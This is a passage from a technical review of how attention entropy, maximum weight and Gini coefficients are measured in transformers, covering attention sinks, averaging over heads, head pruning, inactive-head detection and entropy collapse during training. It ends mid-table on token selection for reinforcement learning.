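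Neither account explains how so many heads come to attend to the same token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism in the Llama and Qwen families. An early feed-forward block adds very large values to a few entries in the vector of the first token or another special token. The model rescales each vector before attention, which makes the other entries in this one negligible. The rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, and so is the key computed from it, which gives heads a consistent key to match.

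*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds the same coincidence in Llama-2-7B. Attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and rises sharply around layer 2, exactly where the length of that token's vector does too. But sinks can form without large entries in the vector. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a variant of attention that eliminated the large entries while the sinks persisted. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that designers can suppress either the sinks or the large entries separately without making the model worse at predicting text. They attribute sinks mainly to the size of the heads' vectors and the lengths of the training texts.

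Attention sinks probably have no single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and reports that other models have sinks even though they lack some of these components.

The location of the sink varies too. In NLLB-200, a translation model, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds sinks at the tag that names the language and at punctuation marks, wherever they occur. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, sinks can shift or vanish between passes. An analysis that always removes the first token would miss these sinks.

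Some newer designs reduce sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that this gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and that Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses it.

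A learnable sink, an extra parameter that absorbs attention in place of a real token, has had more mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested one and found that it took over most of the first token's attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits it. In models with a learnable sink, the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so an analyst has to rescale them before computing any of the three statistics.

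### Separating the sink from the rest

Suppose a head places weight s on the sink. Each of the other weights can be written as (1 − s)bⱼ, where the bⱼ are the remaining weights after rescaling to sum to one. The entropy is then

H = −s ln s − Σⱼ (1 − s)bⱼ ln[(1 − s)bⱼ]

The logarithm of the product splits into ln(1 − s) + ln bⱼ. Since the bⱼ sum to one, this gives

H = [−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)] + (1 − s)H_rest

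The term in square brackets is the entropy of the split between the sink and the other tokens, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. H_rest is the entropy of the other tokens' weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The formula multiplies H_rest by 1 − s, so when the sink is strong, the total entropy depends little on how the head distributes attention among the other tokens.

If s = 0.9 and the 999 other positions have equal weights, the split between the first token and the rest contributes 0.325 nats. The distribution over the rest contributes 0.1 × ln 999, or 0.691, for a total of 1.02 nats. Dividing by ln 1,000 gives a normalised entropy of 0.15, and the effective number of positions is 2.8. These values make the head look focused, even though it spreads its remaining weight evenly over the other 999 positions.

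The next table compares this head with two others that also have 1,000 visible positions.

| Sink weight | Remaining weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Gini coefficient | Normalised entropy of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Even over 999 tokens | 1.02 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.9 | All on one token | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Even over 999 tokens | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |

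Normalised entropy makes the first two heads both look very focused, even though they do opposite things with the text. It also makes the first and third look very different when only the strength of the sink differs. The maximum weight doesn't help, because in all three heads it is the sink weight. In the second head, for example, the token that matters has a weight of 0.1.

This also affects comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues cite average sink weights of 0.467 for models without the gate and 0.048 for models with it. If two heads had these sink weights and spread the rest evenly over 999 tokens, their normalised entropies would be 0.63 and 0.98. A gated model could therefore seem far more diffuse than an ungated one even if its heads attended to the text in the same way. Within a single model such as Llama-2-7B, where the sink appears around layer 2, the next layers could seem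 to focus abruptly.

It is better to report the sink weight and the statistics of the remainder separately. The remainder has n − 1 positions, so its normalised entropy is H_rest / ln(n − 1). With several sinks, s is their combined weight, and the formula gains the term s × H_sinks to account for how that weight is distributed among them.

To find the sinks, Kim and colleagues average the attention that each token receives over all positions in the text. They count a token as a sink if its average is at least half the highest, up to a limit of eight sinks. This works when one token dominates, but it favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. In a 1,000-token text with perfectly even attention, the first token's average would be about 11 times the 500th token's. Comparing each candidate's average with the one it would have under even attention helps correct for this.

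*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to weight the tokens of a response during training, corrects for sinks differently. It sets the first few tokens to the average weight and rescales the others, so that the opening words don't dominate the training signal. When used to measure concentration, however, this method replaces real weights with artificial ones and discards the sink weight, which is useful information.

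When s is 0.999, H_rest describes a thousandth of the head's weight, and the head may be adding very little to the model's state. Such heads should count less than others in an average.

### The order of averaging

Most studies report entropy for a layer or a whole model, so they have to average over heads. They can average the heads' entropies, which measures how widely individual heads spread their attention on average, or average the heads' weights and compute the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the heads' combined attention is spread.

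Suppose one head puts all its weight on "Colosseum" and another puts all its weight on "is". Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. Their averaged distribution has 0.5 on each token and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaging the weights before computing entropy therefore makes two fully focused heads look like one head that divides its attention.

Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of the averaged weights is never below the mean entropy of the heads. The two are equal only when all the heads have the same distribution. The gap measures how much the heads differ from one another and can reach the logarithm of the number of heads, which is 3.47 nats for 32 heads. Averaging the weights first also lowers the maximum weight and the Gini coefficient, or leaves them unchanged.

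*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights of all the heads in a layer before taking the entropy. The tokens it describes as drawing on diffuse context could therefore be ones where each head focuses sharply on a different position. The distinction might still be useful for training, but it describes the layer as a whole and doesn't show that any individual head is diffuse.

Guo and colleagues compute entropy for each head before averaging, as does *Complementary Future Token Pruning for World Action Models* (2026), which studies models that predict future video along with a robot's actions. The latter is a good example of how to report the calculation. It specifies that it takes the entropy separately for each action token and head over a stated set of visual tokens, divides by the logarithm of the number of visual tokens, and then averages. *Where Computation Lives Inside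 TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which studies a model for tabular data, also states that it computes normalised entropy for each sample before averaging.

The effective number of positions has the same problem. If one head has an effective number of 1 and another has 100, neither their mean (50.5) nor the exponential of their mean entropy (10) describes either head.

The choice of positions to average over also matters. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* reports raw entropy for three types of model. For two of them, it averages over many positions in the part of the prompt that contains the test puzzle. For the third, which has a separate encoder to read the prompt, it measures attention to the puzzle from the first output position only. The paper sensibly compares how entropy changes from layer to layer within each model. Ranking the three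 models by their entropy in nats would mean comparing different quantities.

### A few changed heads can vanish in the mean

Even when the order is right, a mean over heads can hide large, important changes in a few of them. If three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads fall from a normalised entropy of 0.8 to 0.2, the model's mean falls by only 0.0125. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, the same change would lower the mean by less than 0.0004. If three other heads rise by the same amount, the mean doesn't change.

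Averaging over texts causes a related problem, because a head can behave differently on different texts. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides heads into "rigid" ones, whose entropy stayed below 0.00001 throughout an input, and "dynamic" ones, whose entropy fluctuated. An entropy that low means one position holds more than 99.9999% of the weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Averaging over both inputs would give a moderate entropy that the head had on neither. The exact threshold doesn't apply to ordinary attention, because Xu and colleagues measured entropy on a compressed version of the attention table, in which a few summary vectors represent each block of tokens.

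To avoid this, researchers can calculate each head's change on the same texts, then plot the changes or report their spread alongside the mean. But testing 144 heads at the 5% level would produce about seven apparent changes by chance even if no head had changed. Researchers should therefore correct for the number of heads tested, or identify the changed heads on one set of texts and confirm them on another.

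### A reporting checklist

A report of attention entropy, the Gini coefficient or the maximum weight should give:

- **Formula:** the base of the logarithm, the number of visible positions n, and any tokens left out.
- **Length:** the range of n in each group, and whether the result survives a comparison at matched positions.
- **Sinks:** how the analysis identified them, their total weight, and the statistics of the rescaled remainder.
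- **Architecture:** whether the model has an output gate or a learnable sink.
- **Scope:** which layers, heads and token positions the figure covers.
- **Order:** whether averaging came before or after the statistic, and in what sequence over heads, positions and texts.
- **Spread:** the changes in individual heads, with the number tested and the correction for it.

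## Describing, ranking and pruning attention heads

Researchers measured attention entropy before the transformer existed. Earlier translation systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Attention set how much each source word contributed to the next translated word. *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) defined attention entropy for Chinese-to-English translation and treated diffuse attention as a flaw that better training could reduce.

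Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, asked whether spread-out attention is a flaw. They trained a German-to-English system and compared its attention with 508 sentences in which people had linked each translated word to its source. Attention for nouns had some of the lowest entropy of any word type and stayed close to the human links. Attention for verbs had higher entropy, and its mismatch with the human links was almost twice as large. Yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs the correlation between entropy and prediction error was low. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb requires information from other parts of the sentence. For example, the system needs information about the subject to choose between "go" and "goes".

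Their system had one attention distribution per output word rather than many heads, so the numbers don't carry over to transformers, but the warning still applies. An analysis that pooled nouns and verbs could link diffuse attention to better predictions simply because verbs have both.

### Broad heads and idle heads in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the entropy of each head's attention in BERT, a transformer in which every token can attend to the whole text. They ran the base version, which has 144 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that they typically put at most 10% of their weight on any one word. The output of such a head is roughly an average of the whole segment.

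In the last layer, attention from BERT's [CLS] token was also diffuse, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective positions. BERT adds this token to the start of every input and was trained to use its final vector to judge whether two passages belonged together. Diffuse attention is expected here because the token has to summarise the whole input.

Concentrated attention sometimes meant that a head was doing nothing. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues computed how sensitive the training loss was to each attention weight and found that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the weight on [SEP] made very little difference. They suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy,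 while words that weren't nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. This head's attention can be concentrated whether or not its function applies, so its average entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Confidence and the heads that survive pruning

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used the maximum weight instead. It studied translation transformers with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. It defined a head's "confidence" as its maximum weight averaged over tokens, leaving out attention to the end-of-sentence symbol. It compared confidence with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed to it.

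The two rankings agreed "to a reasonable extent". Many of the most confident heads attended to the previous or next word, and their average maximum weight was above 0.8. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence and picked out rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. A ranking by maximum weight would therefore undervalue a head that chooses its target fairly reliably but doesn't put much weight on it.

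The paper is better known for its pruning result. On one English-to-Russian dataset, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, so training determined which heads closed. The heads with recognisable roles closed last. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) incorrectly describes this method as pruning by confidence.

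The encoder's other parameters could adapt during this process, which affects how to interpret the result. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that studies which disable heads while holding the others fixed mostly find no strong connection between a head's importance and whether its pattern is interpretable. When the other heads can adapt, the heads that remain tend to be interpretable, but they may have changed so much that they no longer correspond to the original heads. In that case, their importance is weak evidence about the original model.

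*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) proposed an importance score for heads that doesn't depend on any assumption about what useful attention looks like. The score measures how strongly the model's loss would respond to a small change in a multiplier on a head's output. Later pruning methods often start from this gradient-based score, and some add entropy to it.

### Keeping only the most focused heads

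Michalak and Abreu (2025) relied on entropy alone in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. They studied hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state-space layers, and asked whether these models depend on attention to retrieve a specific fact. A state-space layer carries forward a running summary of the text, which is efficient for long texts but preserves exact details poorly.

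One pruning procedure computes the entropy of each head's attention, keeps the k heads per layer with the lowest values, and sets the output of the others to zero. It was tested on three models with 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, each with one relevant statement hidden in irrelevant text. With no attention heads left, all three models failed completely. Jamba-Mini-1.6 still retrieved the statement almost perfectly with 5 of its 32 heads per layer, or about 15%. RecurrentGemma-2B was more fragile, and its accuracy immediately fell to 20% when the procedure removed heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered.

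Michalak and Abreu then tested Jamba more generally on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GLUE, a collection of simpler language tasks. On MMLU, the version that kept only the five most focused heads per layer scored about 6 points below the original, and the version with no attention scored about 42 points below. (According to the paper's abstract, the reduced model preserves 84% of its MMLU performance, which would be a larger loss than 6 points.) On GLUE, the version with no attention did better than the five-head version, scoring 6.6 points below the original rather than 9.1.

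The GLUE result casts doubt on the view that focused heads are the ones worth keeping. Michalak and Abreu take it as a hint that their selection method is suboptimal. The retrieval result doesn't validate the method either, because comparisons with the full model and with no attention show only that some attention is necessary. Evidence that low entropy picks the right heads would have to show that the same number of heads, chosen at random or for high entropy, does worse.

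### Adding entropy to gradient importance

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, do include a random baseline. They argue that gradient importance misses something because it depends on a head's output, and a focused head and a diffuse one can produce similar outputs. Their score is

score = α × importance + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy)

They first rescale importance and entropy to run from 0 to 1 across the model's heads, then remove the heads with the lowest scores. A focused head therefore gets a higher score. The table shows BERT's average score on eight GLUE tasks, which is 86.80 before pruning.

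| Heads removed | Random | Most concentrated first | Lowest gradient importance first | Lowest combined score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

Removing the most concentrated heads first does worse than removing heads at random at 30% and 50% pruning, which is evidence that focused heads in BERT are more useful than average. At 10% it does 0.34 points better than random, a difference that could easily be noise, or may arise because the lowest-entropy heads include idle ones fixed on [SEP]. The table doesn't include results for removing the most diffuse heads first, which would be the most direct test of entropy as a pruning rule.

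Entropy adds less to the combined score than the paper's headline numbers suggest. Choi and colleagues report up to 15.2% better quality and 2.04 times better stability than with gradient importance alone, where stability is measured against the unpruned model. Both figures match one case, the CoLA grammar test with half the heads removed. Across all eight tasks, the combined score beats gradient importance by 0.1 points with 10% of heads removed, 0.7 with 30% and 1.9 with 50%. The paper's average improvement of 8.21% is over random pruning.

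Some of the remaining gain may have causes other than entropy. Choi and colleagues tune α separately for each task and pruning level, while gradient importance has no equivalent setting. On CoLA, gradient importance removed heads mainly from the lower layers, whereas the combined score spread the removals across layers. Removing the same number of heads from each layer under both scores would show whether the spread alone explains the difference.

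The method also works on a larger model, Llama-2-7B, where the combined score improved accuracy over gradient importance by up to 10.54%, averaged over five tasks. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), by contrast, proposes a gradient-based score as an alternative to attention entropy for pruning.

### Weighting heads by their Gini coefficient

Concentration statistics can also help set each head's weight in an explanation of a model's output. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* traces relevance backwards through the layers to map the image regions that mattered to a classification. It gives each head a weight with two parts. One depends on how much gradient flows through the positions the head attends to, and the other is the head's Gini coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients in its layer.

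The main test adds or removes pixels in order of their rank in the map and measures the effect on the model's output, with higher scores for better maps. In one version of the test on ImageNet photographs, the method scored 0.45 with its gradient and Gini parts weighted equally, 0.35 with the gradient part alone, and 0.33 with the Gini part alone. The best competing method scored 0.43.

The weak result for the Gini part alone is not very surprising, because the formula produces fairly even weights. If a layer had two heads with Gini coefficients of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, which is not far from a plain average. In a separate experiment with sharper selection, using only the quarter of heads with the highest Gini coefficients raised the score by 0.264 over using all of them, while using the lowest quarter reduced it by 0.091. Selecting by entropy gave a rise of 0.252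 and a fall of 0.038. The reported spread on each figure is about 0.2, so the choice between the two statistics hardly matters here.

This is good evidence that focused heads make better maps, but not that they matter more to the classification. A head that attends equally to every region gives them all the same relevance, so it can only blur the map, even if the model would fail without it.

*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) addresses a related problem in using attention to decide which parts of an image to discard in models that handle both images and text. It uses only the heads with the highest "confidence", defined as the variance of the attention scores between text and image. Voita and colleagues used "confidence" for the average maximum weight, so readers have to check the formula before comparing confidence across papers.

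### Weight times value

All these methods judge heads by their attention weights, but a head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.01, and 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 1. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.009 and 0.1, so the token with a ninth of the weight contributes about 11 times as much.

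Attention entropy doesn't reveal this. The two weights have an entropy of 0.325 nats. If we rescale the two contributions to sum to one, their entropy is 0.285 nats, so they are about as concentrated as the weights, but on the other token.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether attention weight and vector length are inversely related in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia sequences. They measured the vectors after the head's output matrix, so the lengths reflect what reaches the model's main vector. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so [SEP] tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads use it to do nothing. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

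The problem is therefore worst for special tokens and punctuation. Within a typical head, vector lengths varied by about 22% around their average, so a weight of 0.9 on an ordinary word usually means a large contribution. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length, while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common words through shorter value vectors rather than lower attention weights.

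There is a sound reason to expect focused heads to write more, other things being equal. If the value vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the length of their weighted average is

√(Σⱼ aⱼ²)

If the value vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the length of a head's output is the square root of the sum of its squared attention weights. This is 1 when one position has all the weight and 0.1 when 100 positions share it equally, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is short. It is also another form of the order-2 Rényi entropy. In practice, output length doesn't always follow how concentrated the attention is. A focused head writes almost nothing if its target is an attention sink with a near-zero value vector, and a diffuse head can write a long vector if the tokens it reads have similar values.

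Softmax can also force a head to focus on irrelevant tokens, as with attention sinks. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one relevant token per sequence, and reports that softmax variants whose weights need not sum to one reduced the attention scores of heads that missed that token.

### Twelve ways to find an inactive head

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, carried out the most thorough comparison of these ideas. They scored every head in 14 models, set the output of the supposedly inactive ones to zero, and checked whether the model could still answer MMLU questions. They used six scores:

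| Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average attention entropy | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of the value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output | Low |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gives six more scores, for a total of 12. The scores in the last two rows of the table measure the head output norm, which is the length of the vector a head produces.

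Low entropy is a reason to remove a head here, whereas Michalak and Abreu, and Choi and colleagues, treat it as a reason to keep one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge that very diffuse attention could also indicate inactivity, but they chose not to test this because early layers tend to be important and their heads tend to be diffuse. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues the opposite for high layers, where it expects token vectors to become so similar that attention is nearly uniform and carries little information. If both are right, the same entropy means different things at different depths, and a single cut-off for the whole model will misclassify some heads.

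The experiment varied the cut-off for each score to remove up to about 30% of the heads. It selected heads separately for each input, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. The table shows the largest share of heads that each approach could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, averaged by model family.

| Family | Models | First-token weight | Best of the other 11 scores |
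|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All | 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

On average, about 12% of heads could be removed, compared with under 5% when they were selected by first-token weight. This comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, because the last column uses whichever of 11 scores did best for each model on the same test. But most of the advantage comes from one score, average output norm divided by the layer's average, which removed the most heads in 8 of the 14 models. In those eight, it removed 14.5% of heads on average, compared with 2.9% for first-token weight.

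Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ranked the scores by accuracy over the whole range of cut-offs. Average output norm, with or without the layer adjustment, ranked first for 10 of the 14 models, and the adjusted version was in the top three for 13. First-token weight ranked first for two models.

Average entropy didn't allow the most head removals in any of the 14 models on MMLU, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) or WinoGrande (which asks what a pronoun refers to), with or without the layer adjustment. One would expect this if low-entropy heads include both those fixed on a sink and those that attend sharply to a useful token.

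Low entropy and high first-token weight mostly selected different heads. When each score marked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the lowest-entropy heads were also among those with the most weight on the first token. Random selection would give about 10%. Many concentrated heads in that model must therefore be attending to something else, possibly another sink, a neighbouring word or a relevant name.

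Scores based on weights were also less stable across tests. Marking 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model required a first-token weight cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. The marked heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. Text length probably explains part of this, since the MMLU prompts were about 3,000 tokens long and first-token weight tends to fall as a text grows. For adjusted output norm, the cut-offs were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the marked heads were in similar layers on both tests.

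These results support using output norm to identify heads that a model isn't using, but not yet to speed up a model. Computing the norm requires running the head first, so skipping the head afterwards saves little computation. The experiments also covered only multiple-choice questions, which need a single pass through the model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in longer generated answers, wrongly removing one head could spoil the rest of the answer.

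Output norm can also mislead, because it measures how much a head writes regardless of whether later layers use it, and two heads can write long vectors that cancel each other out. Gradient importance accounts for downstream effects, but only for small changes to the head's output. Setting the output to zero and measuring the result remains the way to check all of these scores.

### Model families and fine-tuning

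The same study compared models by the distribution of scores over all their heads. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. For first-token weight, the distributions clustered by family, so one Qwen2.5 model generally resembled another more than it resembled a Llama or OLMo-2 model. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, which was closer to the Llama models. The Llama models resemble each other partly because Meta created the Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the result to imitate larger models.

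Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the score distributions. The OLMo-2 models are available after each of several stages, including training on example answers and training on human preferences, and at every stage the distributions stayed very close to those of the base model. Across all 12 scores, which include average entropy, each fine-tuned model was closest to its own base model, including the Llama and Qwen models tuned to follow instructions.

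A difference in average concentration between two models may therefore reflect only which company trained them. Individual heads may also have changed even when the distributions match, because the Wasserstein distance would still be zero if two heads had swapped scores.

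## Following and steering training with attention entropy

A transformer can fail suddenly during training, when its loss (the error that training should reduce) starts to oscillate or grow without limit. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that attention entropy often drops towards zero at the same time, which they called entropy collapse. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image model, its attention entropy fell to almost nothing and training diverged. In reinforcement learning, "entropy collapse" usually means a loss of diversity in a model's outputs, as in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026).

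The collapse starts with the queries and keys. According to *QUEST* (2026), when attending to a token reduces the loss, training can lengthen both that token's key and the queries that match it. Longer vectors have larger dot products, so the attention scores grow and softmax gives the token more weight. Long keys can also make the matching queries grow further, reinforcing the growth. In *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, Hong and Lee identify softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores as a primary cause of the collapse.

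Entropy is a good signal here because it directly measures the failure, which is a loss of spread in the attention weights. Using entropy to detect wrong answers, by contrast, requires an assumption about how concentration relates to correctness. During training, a model's entropy can also be compared with its own earlier values, so the architecture and the test text can stay the same.

Healthy training also lowers attention entropy. *$S^3$* (2026) measured it at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, using the same ten passages each time. The entire fall occurred in about the first 2% of training. An alarm should therefore go off only when the fall is unusual compared with healthy runs.

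### How low entropy can go

Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on entropy that depends on the size of the attention scores. Their measure of size, σ, is the product of two spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. One is the norm of the query and key matrices multiplied together, and the other is the norm of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the vectors entering the layer. With T visible positions,

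H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), where β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

The proof treats the scores at one position as a vector, whose length is at most σ. Entropy is lowest when one token has a high score and all the others share the same lower score. The gap between the two scores is then σ√(T/(T − 1)), so β is each other token's weight divided by the top token's weight. The right-hand side of the bound is the entropy in this case. The table shows the lowest entropy the bound allows for 1,000 visible positions.

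| σ | Largest possible weight | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.005 |

Steady growth in the scores can therefore produce an abrupt collapse. But under the bound, a large σ only makes low entropy possible and doesn't guarantee it. For example, if a head gives every token the same large score, σ is large but attention is perfectly even.

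*Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that a head can put a share of at least 1 − ε of its attention on one of N tokens only if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least ln[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε]. Putting 99% of the weight on one of 1,000 tokens, for example, requires a difference of at least 11.5.

### Whether the collapse causes the instability

Zhai and colleagues tried to induce a collapse in an image model that was training normally. They divided all attention scores by a number called the temperature, which they cut from 1 to 0.1, making the scores ten times larger. When they made this change at epoch 10 of 100, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy in the first layer fell sharply and training became unstable. When they made it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed model. Raising the temperature to 100 at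 epoch 10 made attention more even and also hurt performance, but training stayed stable.

Changing the temperature gives better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. It also changes the gradients that reach the queries and keys, which could cause the instability themselves. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

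*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), which studies training runs that fail because of low-precision arithmetic, provides some evidence that interventions should target the queries and keys. Scaling down the query and key weights at a fixed warning point rescued both runs tested, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. A numerical adjustment inside softmax at the same point rescued neither run, and the final losses were 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the scores inside softmax also worked, but only when the cap reduced the gradients sent back to the queries and keys.

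High entropy can also indicate a problem. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes an opposite failure, rank collapse, in which all the token vectors become similar. If the tokens' keys are identical, their attention scores are equal and entropy is at its maximum.

### Keeping the scores under control

Zhai and colleagues proposed σReparam, a remedy that divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a learned number γ, which starts at 1. The size of the matrix then depends only on γ, which training can change smoothly. They trained an image model with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, and seven of the runs diverged. With σReparam, all eight converged, even without the original model's normalisation layers.

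In translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, two of three runs diverged without σReparam and none did with it. The three runs differed only in their random seed. σReparam may have lowered translation quality, since the models with it averaged 28.0 BLEU and the one run without it that didn't diverge scored 29.2.

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes two other remedies, which newer models use. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. *IMU-1* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the result by a learned number γ. If each key has 64 entries, no score can exceed 64γ, so the limit rises with γ. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, reports that learned multipliers kept growing while the loss barely changed, and the developers removed them.

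The other remedy, QK-clip, shrinks a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score passes a threshold. The Kimi K2 language model was trained with QK-clip on 15.5 trillion tokens, reportedly without a spike in the loss. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving model with the threshold set at 1,000. The model's largest dot product was 995 with clipping and 5,125 with query-key normalisation.

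Clipping with a threshold of 1,000 limits the growth of the scores, but a head can still focus completely on one token. With 64-entry keys, a dot product of 1,000 becomes a score of 125 after the usual division by 8, which is more than ten times the range needed to put 99% of the weight on one of 1,000 tokens. Clipping also doesn't prevent every training failure. *Musec* (2026) reports that at a very high learning rate, training diverged both with and without clipping.

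In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) train transformers to estimate how much reward a simulated robot's action will bring. On one group of tasks, enlarging an ordinary transformer from 0.4 to 26 million parameters cut the success rate from 46% to 6% as its attention entropy fell. They added a loss term that steers each layer's entropy towards a chosen target. With this term, performance improved by 43% from the smallest model to the largest, averaged over 25 tasks. A fixed penalty that only pushed entropy up did significantly worse than steering it towards a target.

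Entropy is hard to measure in a large training run because FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, never stores the full table of scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that reading out even the largest score requires modifying this code or repeating the computation. They monitor changes in the query and key weights instead. In a run with a deliberate arithmetic fault, this signal became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. Computing entropy on a few fixed texts at saved checkpoints takes less computation, but could miss a sudden collapse between checkpoints.

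### Learning from focused and diffuse tokens

Entropy can also help choose which tokens a model learns from. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tests this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as it learns to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and an automatic checker rewards those with the correct final result. The reward applies to a whole answer, so training normally weights all of that answer's tokens equally.

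The researchers ranked the tokens within each answer by normalised entropy, computed at layer 20 after averaging the heads' weights. They called the lowest 20% "anchors" and the highest 20% "explorers", then trained each model on only one of these groups. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and average accuracy across AIME and three other maths tests.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | Average |
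|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
| Anchors only | 5.60 | 31.72 |
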